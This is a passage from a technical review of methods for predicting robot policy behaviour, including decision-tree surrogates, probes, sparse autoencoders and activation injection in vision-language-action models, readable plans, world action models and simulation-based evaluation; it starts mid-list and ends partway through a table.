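2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree drive, and look up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these answers to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat.

A small tree cannot match the network everywhere, so VIPER concentrates on the states where a mistake is expensive. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. VIPER picks training states in proportion to

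$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is large when the worst action would be a disaster and close to zero when any action will do.

The finished tree is simple enough to analyze with a proof program, and Bastani and colleagues proved properties of trees for small control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Such a proof applies to the robot only if the tree controls it. If the network still controls the robot, the tree can only be used to predict what the network will do.

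### Rules fitted to recorded decisions

Some robots have no network to copy. A POMCP planner, for example, simulates many possible futures before each move and takes the action with the best average result, so its policy exists only as the decisions it makes. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) presents XPOMCP, which fits logical rules to records of those decisions.

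One test robot travels along a path of eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot cannot observe a segment's difficulty directly, so it keeps a probability for each possibility, together called its belief, and chooses to go slow, medium or fast. An expert writes a rule that the robot goes fast exactly when the probability of "clear" is at least $x_1$ or the probability of "heavily obstructed" is at most $x_2$, leaving the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ open. A solver then looks for the thresholds that minimize the number of recorded decisions the rule gets wrong, so a few odd decisions do not rule out an otherwise good rule. If several pairs of thresholds tie, the solver takes the pair closest to the recorded probabilities.

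The decisions that break the rule are often the most useful output. Some fall just past a threshold and only show that the rule is approximate, while others are far away and may be errors in the planner. XPOMCP separates them with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i} - \sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

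Under a simplified rule, the robot goes fast when it is at least 90% sure that the segment is clear. If it goes fast with a belief of 88% clear, 8% light and 4% heavy, the nearest belief that satisfies the rule is only about 0.02 away. If it goes fast with a belief of 10% clear, 5% light and 85% heavy, the distance is about 0.63, and someone should look into the decision.

XPOMCP can also turn the rule into a shield, which removes forbidden actions before the planner searches. A shielded robot is easier to predict because the shield enforces part of the account of its behavior. In tests with deliberately mistuned planners, the shield also improved performance.

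Anyone can check a readable rule by hand, and doing so reveals a flaw in the paper's example. At full speed, the chance of a collision is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one. Mazzi and colleagues require thresholds that keep the estimated risk under 5%, and $x_1 = 0.90$ with $x_2 = 0.03$ gives 4.0%. But the rule joins its two conditions with "or". If the robot assigns a 97% probability to light obstruction and 3% to heavy obstruction, it meets the second condition, so the rule lets it go fast at a collision risk of 11%.

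*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers users' questions about a robot's behaviour. The system builds a statistical model of that behaviour from recorded runs, and a programmer supplies a vocabulary of yes-or-no descriptions, such as "a person is near". When a user asks "When do you stop?", the system collects the recorded states in which the robot stopped and searches for a short combination of descriptions that is true of those states and no others. Users can also ask the system to predict what the robot will do under given conditions. The answer can only be as good as the records for those conditions, and it can't include anything outside the vocabulary.

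### Fidelity and its limits

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the probability that it chooses the same action as the policy:

$$F_D = P_{s \sim D}\big(\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate and $D$ is the mix of situations used to compare them. A fidelity figure means little without $D$. The fitting procedure makes fidelity high almost automatically on states the robot has visited, but fidelity could have any value on other states.

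Suppose that in all the recorded runs, people stood close to the canteen robot from noon to two and at no other time. The network slows the robot down when a person is within a metre. A tree that tests the time instead matches every recorded decision, so its fidelity is 100%. When a cleaner walks up at four o'clock, the tree predicts full speed, but the robot slows down. That mistake is harmless, but the same records would also fit a network that relies on the time and a tree that tests distance. That tree would predict that the robot slows down for the cleaner when it actually continues at full speed.

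Fresh tests help only with the kind of situation they sample. If a surrogate agrees with the policy in 1,000 independent new situations, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees in fewer than about 0.3% of situations of that kind. This bound may not apply to the cleaner at four o'clock, because the tests may not have sampled situations like that one.

Even a surrogate that really does match the policy on 99% of steps will match a whole run of 150 steps only 22% of the time, if its errors are independent. Or its few errors may all occur when a diner reaches across the table.

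VLAs add a more basic difficulty because they take images as input. A decision tree is readable when it splits on distances or speeds, but not when it splits on the brightness of individual pixels. Someone would first have to extract named quantities from the images, and the tree would then miss anything else in them that affects the policy. Most attempts to read VLAs therefore start from the activations.

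### Decodable is not the same as used

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear probe tests whether such a list contains a particular fact. The analyst records activations $h$ in many situations where the fact $y$ is known, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

comes close to $y$. If this also works on activations that the analyst held back, a simple weighted sum can recover the fact from that layer.

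Probes on VLAs have been very accurate. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied six policies in more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. In each of the five policies that take written instructions, a probe on the late layers identified the category of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. In GR00T N1.5, a probe distinguished successes from failures with 96.4% accuracy. Failure alarms such as SAFE use the same kind of signal.

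These robots often don't do what the instruction tells them. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the words "do not" followed by the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, slightly more often than with the normal instruction. They also changed the name of the object in the instruction while leaving the scene alone. This made no detectable difference to where the gripper ended up, in 220 runs on one group of tasks and 180 on another.

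A network can contain a fact without using it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, $h_1$, is $+1$ for a red cup and $-1$ for a blue one, and the second, $h_2$, is the cup's position. The next layer computes the arm's command as $2h_2$. A probe can read the colour perfectly from $h_1$, but the colour has no effect on the command. An inspector who relied on the probe would wrongly expect the robot to treat red and blue cups differently.

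To find out whether the policy uses a fact, researchers change the activations and watch what the robot does. Grant and colleagues tested whether π0.5 uses its instruction. When they replaced the instruction with filler words, the robot completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. When they then added a single direction, calculated from runs with the real instruction, to the activations of an early layer, the robot completed the task in 113 of 150 runs. It succeeded in 6 of 150 runs with a random direction of the same size and 139 of 150 with the real instruction. So π0.5 uses its instruction, at least to choose among several possible tasks in one scene. A pilot experiment had found no effect at layers 9 and 13, so the depth at which a probe can read the instruction does not reliably show where the policy uses it.

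### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder makes its own list. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. In the version that Grant and colleagues used,

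$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + b$$

where TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. For a layer with 1,024 activations, $z$ has up to 8,192 entries. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. An analyst names a feature by checking when it is active. Across more than 520 autoencoders, Grant and colleagues identified 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" and "bowl".

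A sparse autoencoder is in effect a surrogate for one layer, and researchers in 2026 have tested its fidelity more severely than VIPER's generation could with agreement on recorded states. They put the reconstruction in place of the real activations and let the robot run. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, did so on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks. Their results include these:

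| Policy and layer | Variation reproduced | Success with real activations | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The reconstruction that scores best on recorded data disables the robot, while the worst-scoring one does no harm. Jin and colleagues attribute this to how each policy produces actions. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 fixed options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. These mistakes build up until the arm stops moving. The images then stop changing, so the policy never recovers. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors.

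Small choices in building the autoencoder also matter. π0.5 keeps separate activations for each of the 50 steps in its action chunk. When Grant and colleagues averaged over the 50 steps before extracting features, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When they handled each step separately, it was 81.3%. Averaging removed the difference between approaching an object and letting go of it, even though the autoencoder's error was still low.

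### Predicting what a feature does

If a label such as "slow" describes what a neuron does, an analyst should be able to turn the neuron up and predict the result. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this with labels that owe nothing to the robot's behaviour. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

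$$\sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector. VLAs grow out of models that produce text, so each $w_i$ favours some words in the vocabulary over others, and those words supply the label. The researchers chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons with labels related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value while the policy ran.

In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups moved the arm 27.73% further than the "slow" groups on average, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to large depending on the settings. On a real arm, with a version of π0, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" differed little from no intervention. The speed result is weaker evidence because the arm never moved under the "slow" setting. To compare like with like, the researchers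 calculated the commands for every variant but executed only the unmodified ones. Häon and colleagues warn that the labels can be ambiguous, since "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck" may share neurons, and that a neuron aligned with "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movements instead of words. They reduced each recorded gripper path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce it to within a set error. This gave about four to seven key moments per run. Within each task, they grouped similar moments, such as grasps or releases, and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the runs. Then they ranked the features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. The ranking needs no human labels, but it misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

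They then silenced one highly ranked feature at a time. In OpenVLA, this lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 points for features chosen for high activity throughout the task and no drop for randomly chosen ones. So the timing of a feature is informative in this policy. In π0.5, silencing a feature in the part that handles images and language lowered success by at most 2.8 points, but in the action expert, the part that produces movements, success fell to between 0% and 15.2%, whichever ranking was used to choose the feature.

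If a policy's performance collapses when a feature is silenced, the policy needs that feature, but the collapse doesn't show what the feature does. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, silencing a feature selected for one task damaged other tasks about as much. An inspector who saw a "grasp the bowl" feature fail could therefore predict that the robot would perform worse, but not on which task.

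Jin and colleagues also scaled features up by half and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. One feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm. Another, drawn at random for comparison, raised it by 6.1 cm, so the ranking cannot account for that increase. Every run still succeeded. On a real arm that approached red or yellow chips, suppressing features in a late layer of the action expert made the arm stop further from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

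*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides the most direct test on new situations. A standard feature is a single number, which is awkward for something like a position in space, so the paper uses features that are blocks of three numbers. It searched for the few features that, when edited, would make a robot reach for the other of two objects, then tested the same features on runs left out of the search. For comparison, it swapped in the full set of activations from a run aimed at the other object. In 52 comparisons, editing a single block in a late layer reproduced 99.7% of the full swap's shift, and editing a single standard feature reproduced 98.2%. Editing how the policy represented the images took about 20 blocks, which reproduced 84.6%, or 36 standard features, which reproduced 97.3%.

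They also ran complete tasks on a real robot, shuffling the positions of the objects and the basket each time. The instruction named one object and the edit pointed to the other. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and 75.0% with standard features. The researchers successfully predicted the effect of an edit here, since they had fixed the edit beforehand and the layouts were new. They came closer to forecasting what an unedited robot will do with a feature that becomes active when π0.5 recovers from a failed grasp. They used it to find the parts of the training data that show recoveries, about 1.4% of the total, and trained a new policy without them. As they expected, the new policy took several times longer to reopen a gripper that had closed too early, and it still succeeded in all of its ordinary runs.

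### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues went further than single features and replaced a whole stretch of the computation. They recorded a policy's activations while it performed task A. Then they gave it the scene and instruction of task B and overwrote its activations at chosen layers at every step:

$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}$$

If those activations represent a goal, such as picking up the bowl, the arm should head for the bowl wherever it is in scene B. If they represent a path, the arm should follow the path from task A regardless of what is on the table.

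To score a run, the researchers compared the direction of the robot's actions $a_t$ with its actions in ordinary runs of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

A positive value means the robot moves more like it did in task A. The main figures leave out near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is within 0.05 of zero. The last column below includes them.

| Policy | Episodes | Completed task B | Followed task A | Followed task A, near-ties included |
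|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions. Injection at the chosen point did not change its actions, so its result is inconclusive. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure, gripper velocity, and fewer episodes. GR00T's drop from 57.0% to 6.7% comes mostly from that change, so it is hard to tell whether GR00T followed task A at all.

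The π0.5 result also holds under another measure, the shape of the whole path. Across 338 episodes, 87.0% of paths were closer to task A, although this fell to 45.8% for the 24 episodes of long tasks. Random activations of the same size gave 45.5%, which is about chance. Partial replacement can also produce the effect. The robot followed task A in 34 of 35 runs with an even blend of task A's activations and the policy's own, but in only 4 of 35 when task A's activations made up a quarter of the blend.

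Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning stored movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. One of their own results is a reason for caution. When they shuffled the order of task A's recorded steps before injecting them, π0.5 still counted as following task A in 87.0% of runs, compared with 100% when the steps were in the right order. A stored movement played in random order should not look much like the original, so part of the score probably reflects a general pull in one direction.

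The depth of the injection is a bigger problem. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote the last two, just before the output. They report that with the same starting noise, the policy then produces exactly the recorded actions. Injecting this late is close to playing back a recording, which would send the arm to the old coordinates whether or not the policy normally adjusts to the scene. The 99.6% therefore isn't enough to establish how π0.5 works without the injection.

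### What the moved object shows

The same question applies to the experiment on a real arm. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76.2% of ordinary runs. When they injected activations from a task with blocks while instructing the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, it went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they did the reverse, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grip it and went off course. In 49 runs without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

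Next they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and released. It picked up the wrong block if another one was there, and otherwise gripped nothing.

When the same arm received the ordinary instruction with no injected activations, it reached for the object in its new place. The 50 out of 50 result therefore describes the effect of the injected activations and doesn't show that the robot can't cope with moved objects.

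The evidence that moved objects cause failure comes from tests without injection. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that shifts the objects, on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own ordinary runs of one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive batch, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring batches.

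An inspector can therefore predict that a VLA fine-tuned on a narrow set of layouts is likely to fail when objects are in other positions, even if it scores above 90% on its benchmark and nothing blocks the camera's view. This is a reason to test the canteen robot with the washing-up bin in several places. The inspector can't tell from these findings how far the bin can move before the robot starts to fail, and some policies of the same design coped with shifts of 10 cm or more on the real arm. It is also unclear whether the movements are tied to absolute positions or to positions relative to the rest of the scene. The researchers didn't try shifting the entire scene at once, which would distinguish the two.

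Injection is more informative about how a robot fails. When Grant and colleagues interfered with the action expert, the robot moved confidently to the wrong place, whereas interfering with the part that handles images and language tended to make it stall. They suggest using this difference to diagnose real failures, which would help an engineer explain an accident more than it would help a diner anticipate one.

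### How far findings carry over

These results apply to the particular policies tested, and the policies are less directly comparable than they appear in the table of injection results. SmolVLA's 52.1% looks like resistance to injection, which Grant and colleagues attribute to its design of interleaved language and action parts, but some of that apparent resistance may come from a weaker intervention. In the other policies, they overwrote the full output of a layer. SmolVLA's code required them to intervene at a different point, where they overwrote only one contribution to the layer's output and the rest passed through unchanged.

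Other differences are too large to explain that way. When given an empty instruction on tasks with one obvious object to pick up, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.0% of runs and π0.5 in 31.6%, while SmolVLA failed in all 500. Yet a SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82.0% of runs on easy tasks without an instruction. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the architecture. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on the batch of 25 layouts that π0.5 failed on, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of them.

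Features also carry over poorly between policies. Removing a single feature made no difference in 92% of the cases tried in OpenVLA-OFT but in only 28% of those in SmolVLA. Even within one policy, a dictionary of features may fit only the setting it came from. An autoencoder trained on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO reproduced 99% of their variation. It reproduced 34% of the variation in activations from the same layer with a different simulated robot, and in the middle layers it did no better than a constant guess.

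The amount of training data made no difference in the only experiment that varied it. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and injection redirected all three versions in 54 of 54 runs. They expect more varied data to weaken the effect, and they leave open whether it holds for π0.7, whose training was more diverse. Until someone runs these experiments on π0.7, anyone assessing a robot that uses it has no good reason to assume that the π0.5 findings apply.

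## Predicting from the robot's plan or from a simulated run

Some policies compute part of their future behaviour in advance. A VLA produces several actions at a time, a planning program works out a series of moves before making the first, and some recent models also generate pictures of what the robot's cameras will show. Anyone with access to these outputs can use them to forecast what the robot will do, without interpreting activations. If a policy computes nothing in advance, an analyst can still run it in a simulator and see what it does there.

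### Reading the action chunk

The shortest forecast is the action chunk. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA for two-armed robots, outputs one-second chunks of 50 actions. Its forecast therefore reaches one second ahead, unless the robot replans sooner. π0 replans halfway through its chunk, so its forecast reaches half a second ahead. The second half of the chunk shows what the policy would do without a new image, and the next chunk may replace it with different actions.

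In half a second, a diner would hardly have time to move, but a safety program that has the arm's geometry can calculate the gripper's path from the commanded joint angles and block any chunk that would drive the gripper into the diner's hand.

Small errors in carrying out the commands in a chunk can change the result. In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) replayed expert movements with noise added to the joint angles. The replays succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of noise, but only 30% of the time with 0.1 radians.

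Engineers can change how much of each chunk the robot executes before replanning. Executing more extends the forecast, but the robot works longer without a new image. The GreenWAM policy still did better with longer execution in familiar scenes, where executing 8 actions instead of 16 before replanning lowered success by 14.8%.

### Plans in a puzzle game

A planning agent computes well beyond its next action. Chung and colleagues measured how much an observer gains by reading its plan. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The character can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained four agents:

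- MuZero searches before every move. It simulates possible continuations in a learned world model and makes the move that the search visited most often.
- Thinker also has a world model, but it learns how to use the model instead of following a fixed search procedure.
- DRC has no world model, yet it plays better with more computation per move, which suggests that it does some planning in its activations.
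- IMPALA has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

Each agent had its own predictor, a separate network trained on up to 50,000 recorded moves. The predictor had to forecast the agent's next five moves, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right.

The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when it received only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it also received MuZero's plan, the continuation that the search had visited most. If errors were independent, the accuracy per move would be 83% and 97%. MuZero searches again before every move, so it can depart from its plan, but the result implies that it rarely does so within five moves. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

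Activations helped less, giving a moderate improvement for DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations. The activations may contain a plan, or they may only describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from. The experiment doesn't show which is correct, and a successful linear probe wouldn't either.

The researchers also painted one empty square blue in each level and asked the predictors whether the character would stand on it within five moves. The colour had no effect on the game. Plans improved these forecasts too, but activations did not, probably because DRC and IMPALA did not need to represent a square that earned no reward. The planners' world models did represent it, because the researchers had trained them to reproduce everything visible in the level. Similarly, a canteen robot's plan could show that its arm is about to hit a glass only if the robot's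 world model includes the glass.

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. They compare this simulation to putting an animal in an artificial world to see what it does, and reading an agent's inner state to recording the animal's neural activity. The predictor made its best forecasts from the simulated runs, better even than those it made from the planners' plans. Sokoban has simple, fixed rules, and the world model had learned them almost perfectly.

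### When the world model is wrong

Few robots work in surroundings that can be modeled this accurately, so Chung and colleagues made the world model inaccurate in three ways and repeated the experiment.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Example of an error in the predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | cut the size of the network's internal layers from 128 channels to 32 | a box passes through a wall, and the blue square disappears |
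| Random failures | replaced 25% of the agent's moves with no move | the character gradually fades |
| Uncertain position | displayed the character up to one step from its true position | the character disappears |

In the test with random failures, five consecutive moves all take effect only 24% of the time ($0.75^5$). The world model always predicts a single outcome for each move, so it can't represent the chance that a move fails.

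Forecasts of the agent's moves generally lost less accuracy when based on plans than when based on simulations. One reason is that a plan helps to cause the action. If MuZero's world model wrongly allows a box to pass through a wall, MuZero may plan that push and then attempt it, so the plan can correctly predict the move even though it is wrong about where the box ends up. MuZero's search also needs good estimates only of the rewards and of how promising each position is, and these estimates can remain good even when the rest of the predicted state contains errors.

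A simulation is more fragile because each faulty state becomes the policy's next input. IMPALA's training included no levels without a character, so its response to one is weak evidence of how it will act in the real level.

For the blue square, plans gave better predictions in some tests and simulations did in others. Chung and colleagues suspect that the faulty world models often got the event itself wrong, so that better information about the moves did not help.

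The plans and the simulations in this comparison came from different agents, so some of the difference in results may be due to the agents. The researchers didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, because a planner looks ahead at every simulated step, which would have required a world model that works for ten steps instead of five. The three tests also used only one trained agent of each type, compared with three in the main experiment.

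Sokoban is very different from controlling a robot. Five moves can decide a Sokoban level, but five steps of a robot running at 50 steps per second take only a tenth of a second. A robot's commands are also continuous, unlike Sokoban's handful of possible moves, so a forecast of them can be close but almost never exactly right. Chung and colleagues add that simulation may not suit robots whose world model would have to predict camera images. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on a physical robot. The nearest evidence comes from policies that do predict camera images.

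### Does a generated image bind the robot?

A world action model generates images of the near future along with the robot's actions. For a robot that works from cameras, these images are the closest thing to a plan that a person can read. How well they predict what the robot will do depends on whether its actions follow from them.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes several designs. In one of them, a video network first generates future images $\hat o$ from the observation $o$. A second network then works out the action chunk $A$ that would bring them about:

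$$p(\hat o, A \mid o) = p(\hat o \mid o)\; p(A \mid o, \hat o)$$

The actions here depend on the images, so errors in the images can carry over into the actions. Other models generate images and actions together and rely on training to keep the two consistent.

Training doesn't always achieve this. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) passed such a joint model's actions for a robot arm to Ctrl-World, a separate world model that predicts the results of given actions. They found that the joint model could often generate a video of the completed task before it could produce actions that reliably completed it. Anyone who relied on the model's own videos would have expected too many successes.

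Ctrl-World makes its own errors, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. But when Qiao and colleagues trained the actions to agree better with the videos and with a picture of the goal, success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. So at least part of the mismatch was probably real.

Sidorov and colleagues found much closer agreement in a fully trained joint model. They ran it on 50 simulated tasks and compared each generated image with what the robot's head camera saw after the chunk. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the squared error was typically about a ninth of the error from repeating the last image. In 19 of the 20 failures they reviewed in familiar scenes, the generated images had correctly shown what went wrong, such as a block that the gripper never released or an object that landed beside its target. Somebody watching the images could have anticipated these failures,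 though only by one chunk.

The predicted images were less reliable in scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. In these scenes, the robot succeeded in 85% of the runs with the most accurate images and 27% of those with the least accurate, which made up a third of the runs. Thirteen of 20 failures came from how the policy interpreted the changed scene. In some of these, the images did not match what happened, while in others they correctly predicted that the robot would grasp the wrong object.

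A predicted image can also be accurate when the robot is failing. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, scored two other world action models on how well their predicted images matched the real ones. The score distinguished successful runs from failed ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other. These figures overstate how well the score works in general, because they cover only tasks on which successful runs had the higher average score. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs scored higher. A stalled robot leaves the scene unchanged, which makes it easy to predict.

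How much the images influence the actions also varies during a task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran a joint model on five real tasks, then blocked its actions from using the predicted future. With the future blocked, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. In another test, disturbing the middle and distant parts of the predicted future did the most damage during the approach, while the nearest part mattered most during grasping and placing. An inspector can therefore give more weight to images of the distant future while the arm is still travelling than after it has touched something.

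Most of these models don't use the predicted future after producing the actions. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes an exception, FFDC, which compares the prediction with incoming observations and replans when the two no longer match.

### Policies that no longer generate the image

Generating video is slow, so several designs from 2026 use video in training but skip generating it while the robot is working. Training with video seems to provide most of the benefit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) summarises experiments with one such model, Fast-WAM, in which removing video from training lowered performance more than skipping image generation at run time did.

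Models can run much faster when they don't generate full images of the future. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamFree, which computes its visual features from the current observation in a single pass. It runs 17.8 times as fast as a video-generating model with a backbone of the same size. *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ForeWAM, which starts the computation for future images but never finishes the images. It takes 89 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 556 for Fast-WAM. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts only abstract features of future images, with about a nineteenth of the delay of a model that generates video.

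These policies still compute something about the future, but they don't output a picture that a person can check. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) draws a basic distinction between designs that keep the prediction inside the policy and designs that produce it as a separate object.

An inspector with full access could recover part of what is lost. PLaW-VLA's predictions are in the format of a fixed image encoder, so a program could encode the later camera images and measure how far the prediction was off. Jo and colleagues trained probes to recover compressed versions of future images from DreamFree's features. An inspector could look at what such a probe recovers, but the policy doesn't necessarily use that information. The inspector would also have to train the probe, since DreamFree runs without the video model that supervised its training.

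### How far ahead a simulation can reach

Simulation works even if the policy makes no predictions, as long as the analyst can run the policy and has a model of the robot's surroundings. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes an early case in which the robot ran the simulation itself. A small wheeled robot had to travel down a 2.2-metre corridor where five other robots, standing in for inattentive pedestrians, were moving around. About twice a second, the first robot simulated roughly ten seconds of its own and its neighbours' movements for each of several possible actions. It then chose an action that brought it closer to its goal while keeping every other robot at least 22 cm away.

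Without the simulation, the robot was within this distance of another robot 25.2% of the time. With the simulation, this fell to 2.0%, but the trip took 32 seconds instead of 20. Prediction was easy in this experiment because a motion-capture system supplied precise positions and the simulator could exactly copy the program the other robots ran, whereas a canteen robot has no exact model of the diners around it.

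Even in these conditions the simulated paths drifted from the real ones, so the robot discarded each forecast after half a second and made a new one. A short calculation shows how such drift limits the horizon. Suppose that a simulator of the canteen robot misplaces the gripper by $\varepsilon = 1$ mm in every half-second chunk. Each chunk begins from the position that the simulator computed for the previous one, so the old error carries over, multiplied by some factor $\lambda$, and a new error adds to it:

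$$e_{k+1} = \lambda e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^k - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the error is $k\varepsilon$. The factor $\lambda$ is below 1 when the policy corrects deviations, for example when the arm homes in on a washing-up bin it can see. It is above 1 when small differences grow, as when a stack of plates begins to lean.

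| Factor λ | Error after 5 seconds | After 10 seconds | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| 1.2 | 26 mm | 187 mm | 7.3 m |

An error of 7.3 metres is longer than the robot's arm, so by then the forecast contains no information. If the assessor can tolerate an error of 50 mm, the simulation with $\lambda = 1.2$ is usable for 13 chunks, or 6.5 seconds. Halving the error per chunk extends the usable time to only 8 seconds. With $\lambda = 1$, the same improvement would extend it from 25 to 50 seconds. Whether a better simulator is worth building therefore depends a good deal on the task.

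Contact with an object can make a forecast fail sooner. A difference of a millimetre may determine whether the gripper catches the rim of a glass, and if it catches in the simulation but slips in reality, the events in the two runs differ from then on.

Learned world models drift in the same way. Sidorov and colleagues report that GreenWAM accumulates errors in long runs because it continues from its own generated images. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests a released model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on recordings from a real robot. The model had to rank possible actions by how well they would lead to a later state. It favoured the action the robot had actually taken when that state was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps.

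### Testing policies inside generated video

Most researchers use learned simulators to estimate how often a policy succeeds, and a simulation that loses track of the gripper may still give a fair estimate. The policy receives an image and returns an action chunk. A video model then generates the images that should follow from those actions, the policy responds to them, and the cycle continues until a person or a program judges whether the video shows success. Unlike a physics simulator, this method doesn't require engineers to model each object by hand. Like any set of trial runs, it covers only the situations that someone thought to try, unlike a proof, which covers every permitted starting state.

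*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes one of the larger tests, which compared simulated runs with more than 1,600 real trials. The researchers adapted Google's video model Veo 2 to follow robot commands and to show four camera views at once. For ordinary scenes, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in eight-second runs. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were too low.

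They then altered the scenes with an image editor and rebuilt the altered versions in the real world. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Some videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

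Researchers usually summarise such tests with the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the points on a plot of one rate against the other lie exactly on a rising straight line. Four studies report this correlation for other simulators: *PlayWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

| Study | What it compared | Correlation with real success |
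|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | one policy in altered scenes | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | policies that differ in design, training and task | 0.88 |
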